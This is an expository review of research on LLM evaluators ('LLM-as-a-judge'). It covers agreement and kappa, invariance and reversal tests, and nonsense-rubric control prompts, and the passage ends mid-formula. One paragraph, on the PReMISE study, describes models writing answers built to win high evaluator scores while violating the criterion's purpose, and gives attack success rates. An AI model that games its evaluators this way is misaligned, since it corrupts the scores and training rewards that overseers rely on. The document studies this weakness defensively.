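# Do LLM evaluators respond to content or to surface cues? Tests with nonsense and reversed prompts

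## What an LLM evaluator does and how it is usually checked

An LLM evaluator is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. Many papers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adopted. Evaluators are most useful where no simple program can check the result, as with summaries, essays or advice. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for this kind of work and applies it to college chemistry answers, the output of AI research agents and the rewards that steer a model's training.

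### The parts of an evaluation prompt

Suppose a newspaper reports: "The city council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Work will begin in March and take six weeks." Two systems summarize the article. One writes a polished summary: "The city council voted on Monday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Crews will begin work in May and expect to finish within eight weeks." The other writes a clumsy one: "Council vote Tuesday for close Mill Street bridge, need repair. Work begin March, take six week." Depending on its prompt, an evaluator could score the polished summary alone or compare the two.

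| Part of the prompt | Scoring one answer | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate this summary of the article on the criterion below. | Decide which summary of the article does better on the criterion below. |
| Criterion | Factual consistency: no detail in the summary conflicts with the article. | The same |
| Score levels | 5 = no detail conflicts; 4 = one does; 3 = two do; 2 = three do; 1 = four or more do | None |
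| Answer | The polished summary | A: the polished summary. B: the clumsy summary |
| Output format | Reply with one number from 1 to 5. | Reply with A or B. |
| Correct verdict | 2 | B |

Both prompts include the article itself. "Answer" is the general term for the text being evaluated, even when, as here, there is no question. The rubric consists of the criterion and the descriptions of the score levels.

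Prompts in published work have similar parts. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, gave their evaluators a definition of the criterion, descriptions of five score levels and the summary. They also included the source article for every criterion except fluency, which concerns only the summary. They calculated each score by averaging the numerals 1 to 5, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned to them, and rounding the result, rather than using a written reply.

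Single scores and comparisons have different weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while a single score may miss a small difference between two answers. The wording of a criterion also varies between papers. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at three papers that had evaluators rate fluency on the same collection of summaries. One used three levels and its own definition, another asked for one to five stars and explained one star as "disfluency", and the third gave no definition.

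### Comparing verdicts with a reference

Researchers usually check an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with a reference, meaning a human rating or a label known to be correct. (Papers often use "reference answer" for something else, a model solution that some prompts include for the evaluator to grade against.) SummEval, a widely used benchmark, holds 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues used the median of the three expert ratings as their reference.

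Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the evaluator and the reference give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose a person and an evaluator each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 82, so their agreement is 82%. Two raters who passed answers at random at that rate would, on average, both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would also agree on 82%.

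Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement. The most common is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the person and the evaluator had each passed only 50 of the answers and still agreed on 82, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures. On all three, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

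Two evaluators can agree on most cases and still agree no more often than they would by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes a search for inputs that make language models fail, in which three evaluators voted on whether each failure was real. Two of them agreed on 87% of cases. Because one passed 3% of the cases and the other 10%, chance alone would have produced slightly more agreement, and kappa was −0.05.

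Correlation measures how closely the evaluator's ordering of the answers matches the reference's. If people rate four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5 and an evaluator scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, none of the scores match but the order is the same. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n answers whose ranks differ by d, is therefore 1. If the evaluator's scores are 1, 3, 2 and 4, the two middle summaries change places and the correlation drops to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Percent agreement, however, rises from 0 to 25%, because the evaluator and the people both gave the second summary a 3.

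Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same divergence in real data. They had eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs mark the trivia answers of nine models as correct or incorrect. Evaluators that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a system a score more than 10 points away from the human one. The program that only checked whether the answer contained the expected words had a Scott's pi of 0.64, but it ranked the nine systems almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99. Ranking systems well is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator marks single answers correctly.

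Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 evaluators on a set of human preferences in which people could choose either answer or declare a tie. Percent agreement was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. By the formula above, however, 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.78. Most of the gap must have another source, probably that their percent agreement leaves out every item that people judged a tie.

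### How agreement became the usual check

Human ratings had long been the standard for judging generated text, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Anyone proposing a cheaper substitute first had to show that it gave similar results. Chehbouni and colleagues identify this reasoning as convergent validity, a social science term for the idea that a new measure gains credibility if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Early papers on LLM evaluators relied mainly on this kind of evidence, using human ratings from existing benchmarks.

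The best-known result came from Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, collected answers from six models, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers they preferred. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time when ties were left out, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Random guessing would have scored 50% without ties and 33% with them. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

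"Over 80% agreement, the same as between humans" became a standard justification for using evaluators. But many of the comparisons were easy, and the paper reports that agreement was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and approached 100% when one was far better.

Evaluators are now used on questions with much higher stakes, and agreement is still the main check. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as raters of chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for the individual models and was 0.74 for their majority vote. On individual criteria, the majority vote's agreement ranged from 0.34, on whether a reply embellishes, to 0.97, on whether it fails to refer the user to help. Haldar and colleagues found a similar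 spread on SummEval. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for three of the criteria, but on fluency it was negative for both of their evaluators (−0.42 and −0.11). Their rubric may partly explain the negative values, since it penalized formatting problems and all the summaries in SummEval are in lower case.

Such figures describe how often verdicts coincide. They leave open what in the prompt or the answer produced the verdict.

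### Content, surface cues and general impression

A verdict on the polished summary of the bridge article could come from its content, its surface cues or a general impression. When the criterion is factual consistency, the content is the set of details that the article can confirm or contradict: the day of the vote, the month when work starts and the number of weeks. All three are wrong. Surface cues are features that can change a verdict without bearing on the criterion, such as the summary's greater length, correct grammar, confident tone and position as the first of the two answers. A reader who skims the summary may also form a general impression that it is a competent news summary, without checking any dates.

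Whether a feature counts as content or as a surface cue depends on the criterion. Grammar is central to judging fluency but a distraction when judging factual consistency. Length usually counts as a surface cue, but Rao and Callison-Burch include response length among the six criteria of CHARM-100, their test set of 100 chatbot conversations. To expose evaluators that rely on overall quality as a shortcut, they also included conflicts between criteria, such as replies that are factually wrong but naturally written. Such a reply is a discordant item, meaning that the criterion and the general impression lead to different verdicts.

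Some prompts are close to requests for a general impression. The MT-Bench prompts, for example, are instructions to judge the "quality" of a response, with helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail listed as factors to consider. An evaluator that reports its overall view roughly follows such a prompt. Reporting an overall view is a problem when the prompt names one criterion and the verdict still reflects the overall view.

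### Testing for understanding

For testing, "understanding" a criterion can be defined by behavior. An evaluator understands a criterion to the extent that its verdicts change when the criterion or the relevant content changes, and stay the same when only the presentation changes. The definition uses verdicts because people act on them, but a model may contain information that its verdicts don't reflect. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their two evaluators, and these classifiers usually agreed with the experts better than the evaluators' own scores did.

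The two halves of the definition correspond to two types of test that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering for language software. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline should not alter a program's estimate of the customer's satisfaction. A directional test makes a change that should matter and checks that the output moves in the predicted way. Ribeiro and colleagues added sentences such as "You are lame" to the messages and counted a failure if the estimate became clearly more positive. One commercial program failed 21% of the place-name tests and 35% of the tests with added insults. For evaluators, a stricter directional test is appropriate, in which an unchanged verdict also counts as a failure.

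Both types of test compare the evaluator's verdicts with each other, so neither needs a reference for each answer. Both types are necessary because an evaluator that gives every answer the best rating, whichever number represents it, would pass every invariance test and could be caught only by a directional test.

### What "flipped" can mean

Several of these tests reverse something in the prompt, but papers use "reversing" or "flipping" for quite different operations. These operations require different behavior from the evaluator when applied to the bridge summaries.

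| Change | New instruction or layout | Correct behavior | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion reversal | Choose the summary that conflicts with the article more. | The choice moves from the clumsy summary to the polished one. | Directional |
| Scale reversal | 1 = no detail conflicts, and so on up to 5 = four or more do | The polished summary's number moves from 2 to 4, which still stands for three wrong details. | Invariance |
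| Order reversal, answers | The clumsy summary comes first, as A. | The letter moves from B to A, but the chosen summary stays the same. | Invariance |
| Order reversal, score levels | The list starts with level 1, and each number keeps its description. | The polished summary's number stays at 2. | Invariance |

Reversing a scale changes the number the evaluator prints but not the judgment, so the researcher has to convert the number back before comparing scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this by subtracting the reversed score from the sum of the lowest and highest levels. On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2 on the original scale. The paper also runs the unchanged prompt twice to measure repeat agreement, because an evaluator may give different scores to the same prompt.

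The word "flip" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is not the MT-Bench study despite its title, uses "desired flip" for a success, where the verdict reverses after the criterion is reversed. The "position flip rate" of Norman and colleagues counts failures, where the verdict changes after the two answers swap places. Kim and colleagues use "flip agreement" for the share of scores that survive a scale reversal, so a high value is good.

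Criterion reversal and scale reversal can produce the same list of levels. If the criterion becomes factual *inconsistency*, with 5 for four or more conflicting details, the levels are the same as after a scale reversal, and the polished summary should receive a 4 in both cases. That 4 means "poor" after a scale reversal and "has much of the quality requested" after a criterion reversal. Asking the evaluator to compare two answers, or to decide whether an answer meets the criterion, avoids the ambiguity because reversing the criterion then requires a different choice.

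## Why agreement with a reference does not show that the criterion was read

An evaluator that matches human raters on 80% of answers may have applied the criterion to each one. It may also have formed a general impression of each answer and reported that, ignoring the criterion. The 80% favors the first hypothesis only so far as the second predicts a lower figure. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

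odds after a match = odds before × P(match if the evaluator reads the criterion) / P(match if it reports a general impression)

If a match is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however many matches follow.

### An example with 100 answers

In an invented example, two evaluators pass or fail 100 answers on factual consistency, and the reference is always right. On 80 answers, the criterion and the general impression lead to the same verdict, because each is either accurate and well written or inaccurate and badly written. The other 20 are discordant items, like the polished bridge summary with three wrong details.

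One evaluator reports only its general impression. It matches the reference on all 80 concordant items and none of the 20 discordant ones. The other reads the criterion but gets one answer in five wrong at random, so on average it matches the reference on 64 of the concordant items and 16 of the discordant ones, which is also 80 in total.

| Evaluator | Matches on 80 concordant items | Matches on 20 discordant items | Total | Matches with the original reference after the criterion is reversed |
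|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a general impression | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Reads the criterion, with 20% random error | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20 |

Correcting for chance does not distinguish the two evaluators. If half the answers deserve a pass and both evaluators pass half, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6 for both. The impression-only evaluator matches the reference more often than chance because polish and accuracy go together on most of the answers.

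The discordant items distinguish the impression-only evaluator from the reader. A match on a concordant item has probability 1 for the impression-only evaluator and 0.8 for the reader, so it is slight evidence against reading. On a discordant item, the probabilities are 0 and 0.8. Even if the impression-only evaluator departed from its impression at random 5% of the time, one match on a discordant item would favor the reader by 16 to 1 (0.8 / 0.05).

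Very high agreement can be informative. An evaluator that matched 95 of these 100 answers must have got at least 15 of the 20 discordant items right, which a general impression cannot explain. But we can only infer this if we know how many items are discordant.

Changing the criterion avoids that requirement. Suppose the new instruction is to pass exactly the answers that failed under the old one. The impression-only evaluator repeats its verdicts and still matches the original reference on 80 answers. The evaluator that reads the criterion gets 80 right under the new instruction, so it matches the original reference on only 20. Tests that remove, garble or reverse the criterion rely on this difference.

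### How far a rival explanation can get on real data

In published datasets, rules that don't use the answer's text can match human labels about as often as evaluators that read it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three language models and two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of text. They sampled items from seven public datasets with human judgments. One dataset contains long answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time. The three language models matched it between 65.0% and 71.6% of the time, and none differed significantly from the rule.

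On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies, always naming the most common level for each criterion gave 60.0% exact matches, while the language models scored between 39% and 55%. Both rules had an advantage, since Rao and Callison-Burch fitted them to the same items they tested them on. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses put the evaluators ahead of both rules, so the evaluators were picking up something from the answers that the percentage of exact matches could not show.

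In HelpSteer2, the correctness criterion concerns facts, but the human correctness ratings in the sample correlated at 0.94 with the ratings for overall helpfulness. An evaluator that rated only helpfulness would therefore appear to judge correctness very well against these ratings.

Chehbouni and colleagues identify this weakness in convergent validity. The human ratings may not be valid themselves, because they often rest on vague instructions and undefined criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of such ratings that found no settled practice for defining criteria. They also point to discriminant validity, which requires that a measure of one quality not simply track another. Agreement on a single criterion cannot establish that. By their account, researchers have tested the stability of evaluators' verdicts far more than what those verdicts measure.

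### Agreement among evaluators

When human labels are scarce, researchers often compare evaluators with each other. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks for magistrates, had four language models grade the same systems. The four resulting rankings had a coefficient of concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper takes this as a sign that the evaluators were responding to real differences in quality. That is plausible, but evaluators that all favored polished prose would also agree.

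In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that shared taste explains much of this agreement. They gave 100 writing tasks to 32 language models and had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the results at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. When they averaged each model's scores, the evaluators ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But among outputs from a single model, the correlation between two evaluators' scores averaged 0.72.

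Agreement is higher on system averages than on single answers, but this is weak evidence of shared surface habits. Careful but imperfect readers would also show such a gap, because averaging 100 scores cancels most random error and the systems differed widely, with mean scores from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10.

The second experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. Each evaluator wrote down what it knew about the type of text, listed biases it might have, wrote its own rubric and then scored the answers. On the output of two systems, the average correlation between evaluators was 0.24. Song and colleagues then gave all the evaluators the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still let each write its own scoring criteria. The correlation rose to 0.62. The increase is about 62% of the new correlation, which is why Song and colleagues say that sharing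 a rubric's structure restores 62% of total agreement.

Song and colleagues conclude that the usual agreement is largely an illusion sustained by shared rubrics and surface habits. But evaluators with different rubrics may disagree because they are measuring different things. For a Gothic horror story, one rubric might reward dread and another psychological ambiguity. Two careful human graders would disagree if they used those rubrics, and would agree more once they scored the same qualities. Both the reader hypothesis and the surface-habit hypothesis therefore predict the rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.62.

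The results by subject have the same ambiguity. Compared with a standard rubric, the new procedure raised agreement by 0.22 on education tasks and 0.27 on academic ones, and lowered it by 0.06 on literary ones. Song and colleagues reason that random noise would have lowered agreement everywhere. But we would also expect this pattern if independently written rubrics resemble each other most in fields with settled standards.

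Song and colleagues' best evidence that evaluators rely on surface cues is a single case. One system wrote an investor pitch for a company selling school tutoring in China, a business the government had banned in 2021. With the standard rubric, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. After the evaluators had written out their knowledge of the field, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT gave it 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The case shows that several evaluators can miss a fatal flaw and give high scores, but not how often this happens, because Song and colleagues picked it from the cases with the largest disagreements and had no human labels for any of the answers.

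Studies with human labels find that the gap between evaluators' consensus and human judgment depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five evaluators and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, the average correlation between an evaluator and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. For two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that after rubrics were clarified without using human labels, evaluators agreed more with each other but no more with people.

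Agreement is also a poor guide to whether an evaluator can be fooled. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one language model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which did not see the scores, checked whether the high-scoring ones violated that purpose. The researchers compared rubrics from several automatic methods. With rubrics from Inverse CAI, Krippendorff's alpha between evaluators was 0.56 and 52% of the attacks succeeded. With those from Auto-Rubric, alpha was only 0.32, but 30% succeeded. AgentEval had the highest alpha, 0.58, and a success rate of 33%. People confirmed only about 73% of the violations that the checking model reported.

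### Whether verdicts follow from the criteria

Another way to look for a general impression is to examine how an evaluator's own scores fit together. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark built from 500 difficult user queries. For each query, an evaluator compared a system's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the overall verdict follows from the criteria, the five scores should predict it. Feuer and colleagues fitted the equation

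overall = β₀ + β₁ · correctness + β₂ · completeness + β₃ · safety + β₄ · conciseness + β₅ · style + error

and a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores. They then calculated the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the better of the two left unexplained.

| Evaluator | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
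| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers prompted evaluators to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of query, so a faithful evaluator could weight safety heavily in one case and style in another. One equation for all queries would count some of that variation as unexplained. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a verdict, which adds noise. Still, varying weights alone seem unlikely to account for 90%. The figures also may not apply to current models, which are well ahead of the four tested.

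Feuer and colleagues also found that the scores for different criteria were nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations often above 0.93. They take this as a failure of discriminant validity. Researchers who study human raters call the same pattern a halo effect, in which one overall opinion influences every score.

Scores on different criteria can correlate without a halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of twelve evaluators grading essays, therefore estimates each essay's quality and each rater's severity first, then measures how strongly the remaining differences correlate across criteria. This residual correlation averaged 0.26 for the evaluators. For trained human raters, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, so the evaluators' halo was stronger than that of the first group and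 about as strong as that of the second.

On SummEval, Haldar and colleagues found that two LLM evaluators separated the four criteria about as sharply as the experts did, and much more sharply than the crowd workers, but grouped the criteria differently from the experts. LLM evaluators therefore do not always collapse criteria together, but even when they keep them apart, their scores may not measure what the experts' scores measure.

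A single general impression behind every score does not easily explain both of Feuer and colleagues' results. It would produce similar scores on all five criteria, but those scores would also predict the evaluator's overall verdict well. An overall verdict that the criteria barely predict looks more like noise, or like an impression that the five scores do not capture. Either way, the evaluator could still agree with human preferences often enough to pass the usual check.

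### Low agreement from a literal reading

An evaluator can also read the criterion and still disagree with the reference. In the 100-answer example, suppose the raters followed an unwritten rule, and their verdicts differed from the written criterion's on 40 answers. An evaluator that applied the written criterion perfectly would match them on only 60. If an evaluator that ignored the criterion and judged by general impression still matched them on 80, it would appear to be the better one.

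Rao and Callison-Burch found several cases that may work this way. One of their datasets contains essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which two trained raters scored from 1 to 5. The grammar levels range from errors "throughout" to "few or no errors", with "many", "some" and "minimal" errors in between. The two raters chose the same grammar level for 50.4% of essays. Three language models and a decision model called Jev each matched the human label on at most 19% of essays, and on average they scored the essays between one and two levels too low.

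For one essay, both raters chose level 2, "many errors", while all the evaluators chose level 1. Gemini's output cited errors in virtually every clause, which fits the word "throughout" in level 1. The raters had probably learned in training what counts as "many" for a teenager still learning English. The evaluators had only the written levels and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility".

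Two further results support this account. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every score by one level, exact agreement across all six writing criteria rose to between 47% and 60%, close to the raters' 51%. The evaluators also came much closer to the raters on cohesion, whose levels describe features a reader can point to, such as transitional words.

In other cases the human label is hard to defend from the criterion's text. One criterion was whether a chatbot's reply made good use of a given fact. For 18 replies no fact had been supplied, yet the raters marked all 18 as meeting the criterion. Each language model rejected 12 or 13 of them. Raters also gave the top factuality rating, "entirely accurate", to an answer stating that an SD card needs no power supply. The language models identified the error and chose "partially accurate".

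Rao and Callison-Burch offer the literal-reading explanation cautiously, since they arrived at it after seeing the errors and never tested it by rewriting a rubric. A shared reluctance to give top scores or similar training could produce the same low scores. The wording alone evidently does not force an evaluator to score low, because the second decision model they tested, Perplexity's Decider, received the same wording and matched the essay raters about as often as the raters matched each other.

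The same question arises in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where three evaluators checked research plans against lists of requirements. The evaluators agreed with 89% to 98% of the violations that human experts found, but they were stricter than the experts overall. The paper suggests that the evaluators and experts treated partly met requirements differently.

Low agreement can also depend on which people supply the reference. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one evaluator's scores for the SummEval summaries with the ratings from SummEval's experts and crowd workers. The average correlation over the four criteria was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. Any one crowd worker's ratings predicted the others' average with a correlation above 0.6, so the crowd workers were not answering at random.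 The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the evaluator did. Narayanan also tried six sizes of the same model. From the smallest to the largest, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06, so a researcher with only the crowd ratings would have dismissed all six.

### When a ranking is all the user needs

People who use LLM evaluators can reasonably reply that someone choosing between chatbots wants to know which one is better overall. If an evaluator ranks the systems as people would, it may not matter whether it read the criterion, and errors on single answers may cancel out.

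Search engine research has long worked this way. Researchers compare two rankings of systems with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested small programs that label documents as relevant to a query. Rankings of search systems based on these labels had a tau between 0.87 and 0.94 with the official rankings, which researchers usually accept as high enough for comparing systems.

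A good ranking can come from poor labels, though, as with the trivia answers that Thakur and colleagues studied. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that keeps an initial set of 256 human judgments and marks every other document irrelevant without looking at it. Its labels agreed with the human ones less than chance would predict, with an alpha of −0.34. The resulting ranking of search systems still correlated at 0.70 with the correct one, which is useful to someone who needs only a rough ranking.

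The reply works best when the systems differ widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to reach with a large and varied set of systems, but practitioners often need to compare a few strong systems or two versions of one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how much the result can vary between evaluators. Five evaluators each judged 4,000 comparisons among nine systems, and their verdicts agreed with human votes at a median kappa of 0.217. Two evaluators reached a tau of 0.889, meaning each put 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Two others got 6 pairs wrong, and the last got 15 wrong. With so few systems, tau could not show whether an evaluator's errors were random or favored particular systems.

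Averaging over more answers reduces random errors but not a systematic preference for polish. Suppose system A is accurate in 70 of 100 answers and polished in 60, while system B is accurate in 60 and polished in 80. An evaluator that reports its general impression will rank B above A on accuracy, and a larger sample will make that wrong ranking look more certain. Averaging also doesn't help someone who uses each verdict separately, for instance to block inaccurate answers or to reward a model during training.

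## Removing the criterion or replacing it with nonsense

The simplest way to check whether a criterion affects an evaluator's verdicts is to remove it from the prompt. If the evaluator still agrees with the reference as often as before, that agreement is not evidence that it used the criterion. Researchers can also replace the criterion with other text, such as a rubric for a different task or a string of random letters.

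### The control prompts

The table shows seven versions of a prompt, each applied to the polished bridge summary. The full rubric is the baseline. If it produces clearly higher agreement than another version, that rules out the explanation in the last column of that version's row.

| What the model receives | Example | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The model only calculates how predictable the summary's words are. | Predictable wording is enough. |
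| Generic request | Rate the quality of this summary from 1 to 5. | A general impression is enough. |
| Criterion's name | Rate the factual consistency of this summary from 1 to 5. | The name is enough. |
| Full rubric | The name, the definition and five described levels | (Standard of comparison) |
| Another item's rubric | Completeness of a recipe's ingredient list, with five levels | Any sensible rubric will do. |
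| Scrambled words | "article the detail with no summary conflicts the in" | The rubric's vocabulary is enough. |
| Random strings | "tovk relba mip dro vasket un plor" | Any text in the right layout will do. |

The last three versions test different things. The scrambled version keeps the words "conflicts" and "article", and a capable model can probably reconstruct the sentence, so an evaluator that understands the criterion could still give the same verdicts. Random strings give the model nothing to reconstruct. The recipe rubric has a clear meaning, and every summary of the bridge article deserves its lowest score, so an evaluator that keeps its old verdicts is making a mistake.

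When the criterion is replaced with random strings, no verdict is correct. The most useful reply would be that the criterion is unreadable, but most prompts require a number. Researchers therefore measure how far agreement with the reference falls, which can mislead. Suppose that, in the earlier 100-answer example, the evaluator that reads the criterion falls back on its general impression when the criterion is garbled. It would match the reference on 80 answers with either prompt, but its matches on the discordant items would fall from 16 to 0. In a good test, researchers report those items separately. They also measure how often the two prompts give the same verdict, and compare that with how often the unchanged prompt gives the same verdict when repeated.

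### Where the method came from

This kind of test predates LLM evaluators. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, used it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to join the two sentences. Some contained the right question ("Are we justified in saying that...?"). Misleading templates contained a different question, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates added an unrelated remark, such as that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds. Null templates added no text.

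Most of the models learned from 4 to 256 labeled examples, and they learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions. This held even for GPT-3, the largest model in the study. But labeled examples can reveal the task on their own, and an evaluator usually gets none. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, is therefore the closest parallel to an evaluator, because Webson and Pavlick also tested it without examples. On average, it did better with proper instructions than with any other category of prompt, but some bad prompts worked as well as good ones. When the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, it scored 78%, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question correctly would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

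Replacement text must match the original's length and layout, because deleting an instruction changes more than the prompt's meaning. Models did far worse with null templates than with irrelevant ones, although neither kind described the task. Webson and Pavlick also found that punctuation had a large effect with irrelevant templates and apparently a much smaller one with proper instructions. If an evaluator does worse after a researcher deletes a 100-word rubric, the cause could be the missing criterion or the missing block of text with five numbered levels. A nonsense rubric with the same number of lines, the same punctuation and about the same number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) separates these causes.

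### From no prompt to the full rubric

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested evaluators with the first four versions in the table. They used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria, from the fluency of news summaries to the logic of mathematical solutions. They averaged 20 evaluator scores for each answer and correlated these averages with the human ratings.

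The version without a prompt used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after processing the task and the earlier tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent, conventional text has a low perplexity. The calculation never mentions a criterion, so any agreement with human ratings must come from how familiar the text is to the model.

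| Model | Perplexity | Generic request | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Prometheus-2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 |

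When the prompt asked only about quality, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human judgments was 88% of what it was with the full rubric. Adding the criterion's name closed nearly all of the remaining gap, and adding the definition and score levels raised the correlation by 0.001. For Mistral and for Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to evaluate text, perplexity matched human judgments better than scores from the full rubric did.

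On criteria of textual quality, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, against 0.44 for prompting. Much of this lead comes from harmlessness, where perplexity's correlation was 1.000. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that safety training may be the reason, but a perfect correlation more likely means that very few items varied. Across the other six textual-quality criteria that the paper lists individually, perplexity averages 0.47 and the three prompts average between 0.42 and 0.45.

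The full rubric helped more on some datasets than on others. Averaged over models, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic request to 0.340 with the full rubric on TheNextChapter, a set of machine-written stories, and from 0.294 to 0.392 on Roscoe, a set of step-by-step reasoning problems. On TopicalChat, a set of conversations, it rose only from 0.421 to 0.426. Murugadoss and colleagues found the largest gains on criteria such as surprise and empathy in stories. This pattern would be expected if evaluators use rubrics, because a rubric can improve agreement only where the criterion differs from what the evaluator would have judged anyway.

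The prompts differed in more than the criterion, and none controlled for length. The generic and name-only prompts labeled 1 as "bad" and 5 as "very good", while the full-rubric prompt left these labels out. The name-only and full-rubric prompts told the evaluator to base every decision on the rubric, but the generic one did not.

Similar correlations also don't imply similar verdicts. Suppose that on one criterion, an evaluator's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.414 under one prompt and 0.469 under another. The correlation between the two sets of scores could then be anywhere in the range

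0.414 × 0.469 ± √((1 − 0.414²)(1 − 0.469²))

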